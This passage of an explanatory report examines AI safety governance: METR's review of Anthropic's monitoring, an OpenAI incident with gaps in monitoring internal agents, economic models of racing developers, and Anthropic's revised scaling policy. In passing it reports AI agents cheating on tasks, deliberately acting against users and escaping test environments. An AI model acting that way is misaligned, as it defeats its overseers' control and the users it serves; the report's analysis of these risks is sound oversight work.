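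However, METR reached that conclusion mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training methods. It found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

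METR's finding of "low risk" is less reassuring than it sounds. Risk may be low because Anthropic monitors its models well or because the models can't yet do much harm. If it is the latter, the monitoring has to improve before the models become more capable, and Anthropic makes them more capable with each release. Nothing in METR's finding suggests that Anthropic needs anyone's permission to monitor its models better. It could also tell the public more about where its monitoring falls short, although it may have good security reasons to withhold some of the examples.

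Perhaps no developer, however well run, can currently rule out misalignment, because researchers lack reliable methods for doing so. The review therefore covers both a weakness that Anthropic can repair now and a scientific problem that it can work on but can't solve just by deciding to.

METR's own position deserves some caution because it has run pilot projects with several of the companies it assesses, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and depends on them for access to unreleased models and private records. That access gives METR knowledge that other outsiders lack, but also a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Its criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that the relationship has not silenced it.

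### How a warning becomes normal

The normalisation of deviance, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan described in a 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, could explain the missed warnings at OpenAI. People depart slightly from a safety standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard, from which the next departure starts. This doesn't require reckless or incompetent staff, or any intent to harm, and the people involved may sincerely believe at each step that they are being careful.

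Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI developers are prone to the same process, through four mechanisms. The first is production pressure, under which people who urge caution have to prove that something is dangerous, when others should have to prove that it is safe. The second is false assurance, in which developers treat a lack of accidents as proof of safety. The third is what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, in which division of labour keeps information from those who need it, even when nobody is hiding anything. The fourth is the erosion of independent oversight, as inspectors come to trust and rely on the companies they inspect.

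Their three historical cases each illustrate some of these mechanisms. Before Challenger's last flight in January 1986, engineers had repeatedly found damage to the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that the seals might fail in the cold, but NASA had already delayed the launch several times and went ahead. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

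At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators had got used to handling small faults without reporting or analysing them. In March 1979 a valve stuck open and the instruments gave confusing readings. The operators misunderstood what was happening inside the reactor, and part of its core melted.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aeroplanes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. Boeing had gradually given this software more power and let it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable when it was made. Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis on behalf of the American aviation regulator. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) notes that Boeing had also cited the software's good record in a military tanker, although the software worked differently in the 737 MAX.

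Structural secrecy fits the OpenAI case best. One team saw the message board in May and a second group of staff saw it in June, but the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about it. False assurance is also plausible. Developers had long been used to models cheating on their tasks, and OpenAI describes such cheating as a common problem that it constantly works to correct. An agent that looked for answers in the wrong place may have seemed like more of the same. The advice of 27 June would then make sense, but OpenAI gives no reason for it, so this explanation is a guess.

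In other respects the comparison is weaker. NASA's engineers spent years getting used to damaged seals, while at OpenAI only about six weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board and the July break-in, which is little time for a habit to form. NASA drifted from a standard it already had, whereas OpenAI's framework may have had no rule for this situation. If so, OpenAI needs to write a rule rather than find out why it stopped following one. Staff may also have failed to recognise something new.

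Kroll and colleagues' explanation fits both a drifting company and an unprepared one. They reject the idea that great industrial disasters are freak accidents, because in the cases they review people knew about the hazards and did not act on them. Some hazards of AI agents were also known before the break-in. Two months earlier, in May 2026, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes by escaping from test environments, according to The Decoder. OpenAI was one of four companies that supplied models and information for the report, so it had reason to expect misbehaviour of this general kind, even if the message board itself was a surprise.

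Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. They chose disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so an organisation that drifted for years without an accident would not be in their sample. They also point out that AI developers talk far more about the dangers of their own work than NASA or Boeing did, but they doubt that awareness is enough without organisational change.

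They propose distinguishing learning from drifting standards by checking whether a company changes its safety rules in response to new information about safety or to competitors' actions. OpenAI's changes in August and September followed accidents and made its rules stricter, which looks like learning. Several developers had earlier weakened their pledges to pause, some of them citing competitors, which looks more like drift. One company can do both at once, learning about its servers while weakening its promises about speed. But a few revisions are too small a sample to judge by, and almost any company would tighten its rules straight after a public accident, so revisions made once the accident is no longer news will be better evidence.

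### Did competition cause these lapses anyway?

A critic could accept all this and still say that these failures only look internal, because OpenAI left gaps in its monitoring while hurrying to compete with Anthropic, Google and others. Samuel Hammond, whose argument thezvi quotes, blames the recent incidents on monitoring and isolation that were inadequate for the models' abilities. He also describes the American developers as feeling locked into a prisoner's dilemma. He does not directly say that the dilemma caused the inadequate safeguards, but it plausibly could have. If rivals push a company to build a much stronger model every few months, its safeguards may always be designed for the previous one.

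The Boeing case partly supports the critic. According to Barkett and colleagues, Boeing chose to modify an old design because its rival Airbus had announced a new aeroplane, and modifying was faster and cheaper than starting again. Without Airbus, Boeing might not have built the 737 MAX. But competition did not force Boeing to make powerful software depend on one sensor, and Boeing could have changed that while competing just as hard.

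The same reply applies to OpenAI. Even if rivals caused the haste, the company could relieve the effects itself, just as Uber could have ordered its engineers to switch the brake back on. The best evidence is OpenAI's conduct before the break-in, when it was monitoring most of its internal coding agents while facing the same competitors with the same budget. In July it had also tested a new monitoring system by replaying situations in which an internal model had misbehaved, and the system caught considerably more of the bad actions. So the company could build monitors and afford to run them, but it had not extended them to these tests.

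OpenAI says it concentrated its monitors on the work it considered riskiest. If so, it misjudged a risk. Competition may have had little to do with the gap in monitoring, or it may have left OpenAI without enough time or computing power to monitor everything. To tell which, an investigator would need records that OpenAI has not published, such as whether anyone proposed monitoring the security tests before July and why others refused. It would also help to know what the on-call staff thought would happen to them if they stopped an important test unnecessarily.

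The critic's better argument is that pressure from rivals may yet wear down OpenAI's repairs, which are only a few months old. Monitoring at 20% of the computing cost is easy to defend just after an accident, but it will be harder to defend after a quiet year to researchers who want that computing power to match a model that a rival has already released. Competition and the normalisation of deviance would then both push towards cutting the monitoring, since every month without an incident would make it look more wasteful. A board can guard against this by deciding now that nobody may reduce the monitoring without its written consent.

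## Why would competing developers take risks that none of them wants?

Competition would put less strain on each developer's safeguards if all the developers slowed down together, and some of their leaders say they would like that. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, faced the question of whether he would call for a pause that all his competitors were sure to join. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why coordination should be so hard.

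Such remarks don't reveal what a company would do if its rivals stopped. Economists have built simplified mathematical models of the race to study the developers' incentives. These models can show that certain incentives are enough to make developers take risks they would all rather avoid, but the incentives are assumptions, and whether real developers have them has to be checked separately.

### Cutting safety to arrive first

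*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures how much the teams mind losing to each other.

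Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. With *n* teams, it would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in that case the cut makes disaster more likely by *d*. The team stops cutting when *se*/*μ* equals 1/*n*, so it settles on a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or on complete safety if *μ*/(*en*) is more than 1.

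When *μ* and *e* both equal 1, two competing teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. No team gains by this reduction in safety, because all the teams cut safety equally and each is as likely to win as before. With two teams, each can expect a payoff of 1/4, compared with 1/2 if both had chosen complete safety.

A model in which each team chooses only once is limited because the teams cannot react to each other. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race over many rounds, in which simulated developers tend to copy whatever has worked best for others. A developer that ignores safety moves faster, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains.

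If the final prize is large and close, the result depends on the chance of that setback. Suppose reckless developers move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones. If the chance is below about 33%, developers do better on average when all of them are reckless. If it is above about 78%, they learn to be careful without regulation. Only between these thresholds does recklessness spread even though all would be better off being careful. If the prize is a long way off, earnings along the way matter more, and careful developers usually do better. So a race does not by itself create a collective action problem.

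In the main version of this model, the setback hurts only the reckless developer. Han and colleagues report that the results hold when the racers share the harm, but the model does not include harm to the public. They say they turned to theory because data on the AI race are hard to get.

Experiments with human players provide a little data. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a similar game in pairs. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. In each round, a player advances 1 step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. The player ahead at the end wins a large prize but may then lose everything, which is more likely the larger the share of unsafe moves.

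The players were not clearly more careful when that probability could reach 90% than when it could reach only 60%. Many began with an unsafe move. Their later unsafe moves were associated with the opponent's previous move and with who was ahead, although this finding is less secure because it comes from exploratory analysis. It suggests that people in a race may pay more attention to their rivals than to the danger. But the players had no investors to answer to and risked only their game winnings.

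### More competitors, and a race not worth winning

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each company divides its limited resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, each spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

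Once enough companies are competing, they race to achieve AGI even though its expected value is negative. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost every company 20, and that otherwise it earns the winner 10 and the others nothing. Winning is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2, and losing to a rival is worth −8. Every company would prefer that nobody built AGI, which is worth 0, but a company that is sure somebody will build it would rather do so itself. Bueno de Mesquita concludes that executives who call for industry-wide rules while spending billions on the race need not be acting out of public spirit, because rules that also bound their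 rivals could make their own companies better off.

Giving each company more money or computing power always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many companies are competing. With few companies, the extra resources can make AGI safer, because each company can do more safety work as well as move faster. Above the critical number of companies, the extra resources make AGI more dangerous.

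These results depend on the assumptions. In an earlier solo paper, Polborn (2025) modeled the race differently and found that the danger comes from having at least two competitors and that adding more makes them less reckless. In that model, all the players end up equally reckless, and the most reckless of them determines how far they can all go. Armstrong and colleagues also describe an exception to their main result. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners, extra teams make the race safer because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks to catch up.

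Drug companies gain a great deal by reaching the market first, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. But the models of AI races describe a harm that no company could pay for afterwards.

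### The price of a month's delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the pressure to race by calculating how much danger waiting a month must remove before a developer will accept the delay.

Gan's model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical developers each double their computing power every six months. Each chooses a fixed share of it for research into stronger models, puts 5% into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. One developer wins a commercial prize, and finishing early improves a developer's chances. A catastrophe caused by any developer destroys the value of all three.

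The model measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe given that none has happened yet. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 12% over a year, which means about an 11% chance of catastrophe.

Delay gives safety researchers more time, and in the model a year of their work cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two thirds. But delay also prolongs exposure to systems that are already dangerous. In Gan's main scenario, the benefit of the extra research outweighs the harm from longer exposure. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only add to the danger, and the developers would have no reason to slow down, even together.

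The hurdle is the monthly hazard reduction that a developer demands before it accepts a month's delay:

*Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*

Here *N* is the number of developers, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, or how much value a payoff loses if it comes a month later. *k* measures how much arriving early raises the chance of winning the prize, and *p* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Gan sets *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *k* = 0.075 and *p* = 0.5.

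Suppose the three developers are level and one of them delays by a month. It loses 0.25% of the value it has at stake because everything it hopes to earn comes a month later. It also falls behind, which lowers its chance of the prize from 33.3% to about 31.7% and loses it another 2.5%, for a total of 2.75%. In return, the delay makes only its own systems safer, and they account for a third of the industry's danger. Delaying alone is therefore worthwhile only if the safety gained from all three delaying would be worth at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, of the value each has at stake.

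The formula gives the same answer. *Nr* is 3 × 0.25%, or 0.75%, and *k*(*N* − 1)*p* is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%, for a total of 8.25%. Under a common rule all three delay together, so none of them falls behind and the whole reduction in danger counts. The only loss from the month's delay is then the 0.25% from discounting, so the hurdle for a racing developer is 33 times as high as under a common rule.

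The table shows what follows from these hurdles.

| Case (three developers unless stated) | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No common rule, but arriving early does not help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
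| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The rows for different numbers of developers assume that the industry's danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of developers. If each new developer instead adds its own danger, each may do less research as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

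These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on research. Gan then chose *k* so that the model would produce that half, so the model does not predict an 18-month race. In the model, discounting and shared danger together give a hurdle of 0.75%, which is far too low to explain a race this fast if a month's delay would remove 8.3%. Only the contest for the prize can account for the rest in the model.

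Racing is more dangerous than the common rule for two reasons. Developers are in a contest, and each ignores two thirds of the danger that its own speed creates, which is an externality. Together, the contest and the externality add 69 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. The contest's share of that increase depends on which of the two is removed first. If Gan removes the contest first, the chance falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the increase. If Gan first makes each developer count all the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards lowers it to 6%, which is 39% of the increase. The average of the two shares is 65%.

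The order matters because each force strengthens the other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger in effect gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed, including a better chance of the prize. If only one force were at work, developers would use at most about 3% of their computing power for research.

The contest also matters less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. The contest then accounts for 69% of the gap if Gan removes it before the externality and 20% if Gan removes it afterwards. The average is 44%, so the externality becomes the larger cause.

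Gan also cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% to 10%. Those estimates were not for a race at full speed, which should be riskier. But if the risk at full speed were below about 12%, developers would spend more than half their computing power on research even if arriving first won them nothing, so the contest would no longer be needed to explain the race.

In the model, requiring every developer to spend 25% of its computing power on safety would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The chance would fall further if developers did not respond to the lower danger by racing harder. Restraint by one developer achieves much less than a common rule. If all developers published their research findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and foreign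 competitors can also read what they publish.

The model's simplest assumptions are its least realistic. A research share of 0.06% produces meaningful progress only because the model assumes that computing power grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months. Unlike the developers in the model, real ones can change their plans when a rival does, and they earn money from customers during development. The model also leaves out the public's losses in a catastrophe and gains from better AI, so its common rule is best for the developers but not necessarily for everyone.

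### Would greater danger stop the race?

Even a 75% chance of catastrophe may not frighten developers into stopping. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to a race in which the winner takes everything and the harm falls on winner and loser alike. In the invented example above, winning was worth −2 and losing −8. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, winning would be worth −74 and losing −80. Winning would still be better by 6, so the developers would still race.

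Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which developers proceed even though the expected result is negative. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because a larger loss means more races are not worth winning but does not make any developer drop out.

The argument assumes that the rival will go ahead whatever the developer does. If a developer's pause would lead its rival to pause too, pausing makes the catastrophe less likely, and the size of the catastrophe matters to the decision again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow for this possibility in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In their model, two developers can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and each sees what the other is doing. Safety advances at a steady rate, slower than the developers' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced developer is level with safety or behind it. Once it gets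 ahead, both developers risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a month's progress at full speed raises a developer's own profits by 2% and lowers its rival's by 1%, and that safety advances half as fast. If both developers race, each one's profits grow by 1% a month. If both advance only as fast as safety does, profits grow by 0.5%. Racing therefore earns each developer an extra 0.5% a month, and if the hazard is lower than that, only racing can last of the two patterns.

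If the hazard is above 1% a month, only pacing can last. A developer in the lead would then slow down for a while even if its rival never did. By staying level with safety, the leader gives up half of its 2% growth, but it avoids a larger loss from the hazard until the rival catches up. If the hazard is between 0.5% and 1%, either pattern can last. Both developers would prefer pacing, but a developer that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses its lead and gains only a short period of safety. This is much like the stag hunt described earlier, in which each side does best by matching the other.

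When the danger is low, both developers earn more by racing than by pacing, so they take the risk willingly rather than because they are trapped. Only outsiders, whose losses the model leaves out, would want them to slow down.

The result for high danger is only partly reassuring because it depends on where the developers start. If AI is already far ahead of safety, the developers lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, and both race even under the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. The two developers must also agree on how large the danger is and how far safety has advanced, but real developers disagree about both.

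Fudenberg and Koh's result is compatible with Gan's scenario, in which developers race despite a 75% chance of catastrophe. In Gan's model, developers choose their research shares only once, so none can slow down to see whether the others follow. In Tan's model, developers expect their rivals to go ahead regardless. The models differ mainly in whether one developer's restraint can change what another does, which depends partly on what the developers can see.

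### Progress that rivals cannot see

In the middle range of danger, a developer that secretly speeds up must expect its rival to race once the rival finds out. That threat can keep both developers to a safe pace, but it weakens if the rival would take a long time to find out. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's September model, a developer's progress stays hidden until it releases its AI system.

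If the delay is six months and safety advances half as fast as a developer can, a developer that cheats can gain a lead of three months' full-speed work before its rival notices. The rival may then race too, but it won't close the gap, and the cheat keeps the extra profits until disaster strikes. In the middle range, pacing can therefore last only if the delay is short enough, while at low danger it can't last however short the delay. At high danger pacing can last with any delay, although racing can last as well under the looser test of stability that Fudenberg and Koh use for this version.

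Developers often use new models internally before releasing them, so their rivals learn about advances late. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR monitor their unreleased models.

Their earlier model, in *Racing to Ruin*, shows why visibility may not be enough. In that model, a developer that stops can never start again. If each developer sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, both stop by a definite point. But if they learn of a stop only after a delay, neither can count on the other to follow in time, and racing until disaster can become self-enforcing.

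The outcome also depends on how much the developers trust each other. If each believes that the other may well be the kind that never stops, both race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or never. With high trust, endless racing between two rational developers becomes very unlikely. When trust is moderate, faster detection of a rival's stopping can do harm, because each developer loses little by waiting for the other to stop first, and both may wait. If detection is faster still, the problem is solved, because a developer that stops can expect its rival to follow almost immediately.

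Armstrong and colleagues found that information about teams' capabilities makes a race more dangerous. In their two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds if everyone knows how capable both teams are, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. The teams choose only once, so they can't use what they know to reward restraint or punish cheating. Publishing how strong each developer's models are could therefore help developers keep an agreement they have already made, even though it could speed up a race without one.

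### Has competition shortened safety testing?

Most of the direct evidence that real developers behave like those in the models comes from a few news reports. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and money it spent on safety tests. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months to examine GPT-4 but only days for a later model, o3. People involved said the tests had become less thorough and that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), Investing.com's summary, says the newspaper's report was based on eight people familiar with the matter.

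The problem apparently persisted into the following summer. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some testers were getting days instead of weeks before a release, as American developers hurried to bring out new models. But it also reported that good tests of a model's hacking skills use more and more computing power and are becoming too expensive.

These reports fit the models, but they don't isolate the effect of competition. A company might shorten its tests because it has automated them, because it wants to save computing power, or because its managers are confident in the new AI model. To separate these causes, researchers would need the testing times of many AI models, and would have to check whether they were shorter when a rival was about to release something. Only the developers have complete records of these times.

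More scholarly sources add only limited evidence. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that frontier developers neglect catastrophic risks, citing a growing number of stories about hurried tests. It also argues that for many kinds of accident, fierce competition should make companies spend more on safety. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are slow, widespread or hard to trace, but this argument about incentives doesn't measure what companies have done.

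Some evidence also suggests that developers have loosened safeguards. Tan points to safety researchers who resigned from OpenAI and other developers in 2024 and said that release dates were taking priority over safety. They knew their companies from the inside, but people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of the staff. Several developers also weakened their pledges to pause, some citing competitors. This is better evidence because the changes are public, but a company that wanted to drop a pledge for other reasons could use competitors as an excuse.

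OpenAI paused twice in 2026 without waiting for its rivals to stop too, which is evidence against the idea that a developer can't stop unless its rivals do. But both pauses followed accidents, so they show only that a leading developer can resist competitive pressure for a short time when it has an urgent reason.

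## What does a developer achieve by holding back alone?

Anthropic once promised to hold its models back until it had adequate protections, whether or not its rivals did the same. In February 2026 it withdrew most of that promise, arguing that a developer that holds back alone may leave the world less safe. In its safety framework, Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to take alone, which shows where it thinks its own task ends.

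### How Anthropic divided the work

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It listed dangerous abilities that future models might gain, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the protections each would require. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if a model was about to gain such an ability before the protections were ready. Version 3.0 replaced this scheme on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July.

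The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build better protections while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

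The policy contains a table that sets the company's own plans beside its recommendations. Three of its four rows, much shortened, are these:

| What a model could do | What Anthropic plans to do regardless | What every developer should be able to argue convincingly |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve its present protections, such as filters on the model's answers and security controls | Individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights |
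| Stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise governments on the most worrying routes to such weapons | The same holds for well-funded teams, which probably requires security that can resist theft by states |
| Do, or greatly speed up, the work of large research teams, especially in AI | Research new forms of security, log and analyse all critical development work, test its models' behaviour, and publish reports that outsiders review | Neither states nor the developer's own staff, including its chief executive, could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and the model is unlikely to cause one by itself |

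The fourth row covers models that might sabotage the company using them. Anthropic expects to keep meeting the industry-wide standard by itself for this risk and for known weapons, though it gives no guarantee. It makes no such forecast for new weapons. For automated research, Anthropic wrote in February that it could not by itself guarantee the safety of AI that advanced. So the company accepts responsibility for monitoring its own models, but treats protection against states as a task for the industry and governments.

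Competition is only one of the obstacles Anthropic (2026) cited when it announced the change. It also pointed to a report on protecting model weights by RAND, an American research institute. RAND judged the highest security level in the report, meant to stop the most capable intelligence services, to be "currently not possible" and likely to need government help. That obstacle would remain even if a rival held back, although a slower race would leave more time to work on it.

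Anthropic also found it hard to tell when a model had crossed one of its thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Anthropic took precautions anyway, but concluded that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act.

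### When Anthropic would still wait

Three promises in an appendix to the policy depend on competitors. Two of them apply only to models Anthropic calls "highly capable", which correspond to the last row of the table.

If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. The third promise also applies to less capable models. If a competitor adopts a much better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily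 delay anything.

The appendix does not commit Anthropic to wait in a close race, when it has no clear lead and at least one rival is careless. The economic models predict the most danger in this situation. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, but it does not promise to do so.

If a developer promises to hold back only while it is ahead, the length of its lead limits what the promise can achieve. A company that is four months ahead can spend those months on safety, and then the promise ends. To know whether it is ahead, the company also needs clear evidence about competitors' unreleased models, which competitors have good reason to hide.

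Anthropic itself judges whether these conditions hold. It admits that it will often lack the information to be sure and will have to use its best judgement. A member of its staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, settles questions of interpretation. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint directors, but the policy gives the trust no veto.

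Outsiders have some influence. Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports on the dangers of its models. Since April, the trust has been able to ask for an outside review of these reports, and it must approve the reviewers. The reviewers may publish their disagreements, including any about rivals, provided they reveal nothing confidential. A reviewer that has also worked inside a rival company might know that Anthropic had misjudged that rival but be unable to say so.

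Anthropic also defines the threshold at which the two promises to delay apply. In February, it set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July, the test was whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whether progress had doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly included automation. Anthropic specified that steady progress would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI tools. It reasons that steady progress would suggest a continuing trend rather than runaway acceleration. That may be right, but because Anthropic can change the threshold, it can also postpone the point at which its promises apply.

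### What happens when nobody knows

The old policy also let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in some circumstances, which Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The 2023 version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing recklessly towards catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, widened the exception to cases where any developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also press the American government to act. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to pause as binding.

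By this account, all of Anthropic's commitments were already conditional in principle before version 3. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong protections, which it could lower if competitors lacked them. Under version 3, it starts from weaker protections and will raise them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

A developer might promise to keep strong protections unless it learns that its rival lacks them, or to adopt strong protections once it learns that its rival has them. If both developers know everything about each other, the two promises demand much the same. If they know nothing, two developers that made the first promise will both have strong protections, while two that made the second will both have weak ones without breaking it. Frontier developers know little about each other's unreleased models and security, so it matters a good deal whether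 their promises start from strong protections or weak ones.

### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 update to its *Preparedness Framework* still included the first kind of promise. The framework said OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and assess that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause within a day.

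The February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* came closer to what Anthropic does now. It recommended some measures to the industry on the grounds that they would protect society only if all the relevant companies took them. Google DeepMind's own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar measures.

One careless company is enough to release the others from their commitments under both OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's second promise. OpenAI may adjust if "another" developer releases a dangerous system, and Anthropic must match its competitors only if all of them are careful. If three developers' safeguards rate 9, 8 and 3 out of 10, OpenAI's last condition could let the developer at 9 drop as far as 4 because of the one at 3, even though the other has stayed at 8.

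OpenAI's other conditions might prevent such a fall, but the condition about overall risk is weakest when the danger is greatest. If anyone can already get help with a weapon from a careless company's model, a second source adds little risk, so a company that lowers its own safeguards may still meet the condition. Several companies could each reason this way in turn.

The clause may not last in this form. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), but by August the company was rewriting it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had concluded that the text, which dated mostly from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building.

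### The dispute over the dropped promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of Anthropic's version 3, argues that the old promise did harm. He thinks that meeting the security standards expected for the next generation of models would have meant pausing, perhaps for years. Because an honest finding of danger could have led to that pause, he argues, staff were under pressure to say that a model fell just short of the threshold. He thinks a report is easier to write truthfully when it carries no automatic penalty.

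He doesn't think a lone pause would have persuaded anyone either. In the present political climate, he expects it would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and hire staff. He also thinks a company near the front of the race is better placed to propose that everyone slow down. He does not rule out a lone pause in future, but doubts anyone can specify the right circumstances in advance.

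Karnofsky's best evidence is a requirement in Anthropic's old policy for strong defences against people who try to trick a model into helping with chemical or biological weapons. Many teams had to cooperate to build these defences, and Karnofsky believes Anthropic would have done less without the requirement. He infers that a public goal helps when it is demanding but achievable. This supports keeping the goals that one company can achieve, but it is weaker evidence on whether to abandon the others or keep them as a reason to stop.

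He also denies that the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a lone pause as an opportunity. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same. His point is stronger if he means that those companies would also reject a joint pause, because conditional promises would then have no effect on them.

Critics of the change reply that a promise binds nobody if it depends on what rivals do. If every developer waits for proof that the others are careful, all of them can go on as before. Some add that a company hasn't made a real promise if it can rewrite it whenever keeping it becomes burdensome. They say that Anthropic's employees had described the policy as binding, and that people had chosen jobs partly on that understanding. Karnofsky accepts that this is probably partly true but has seen few specific examples.

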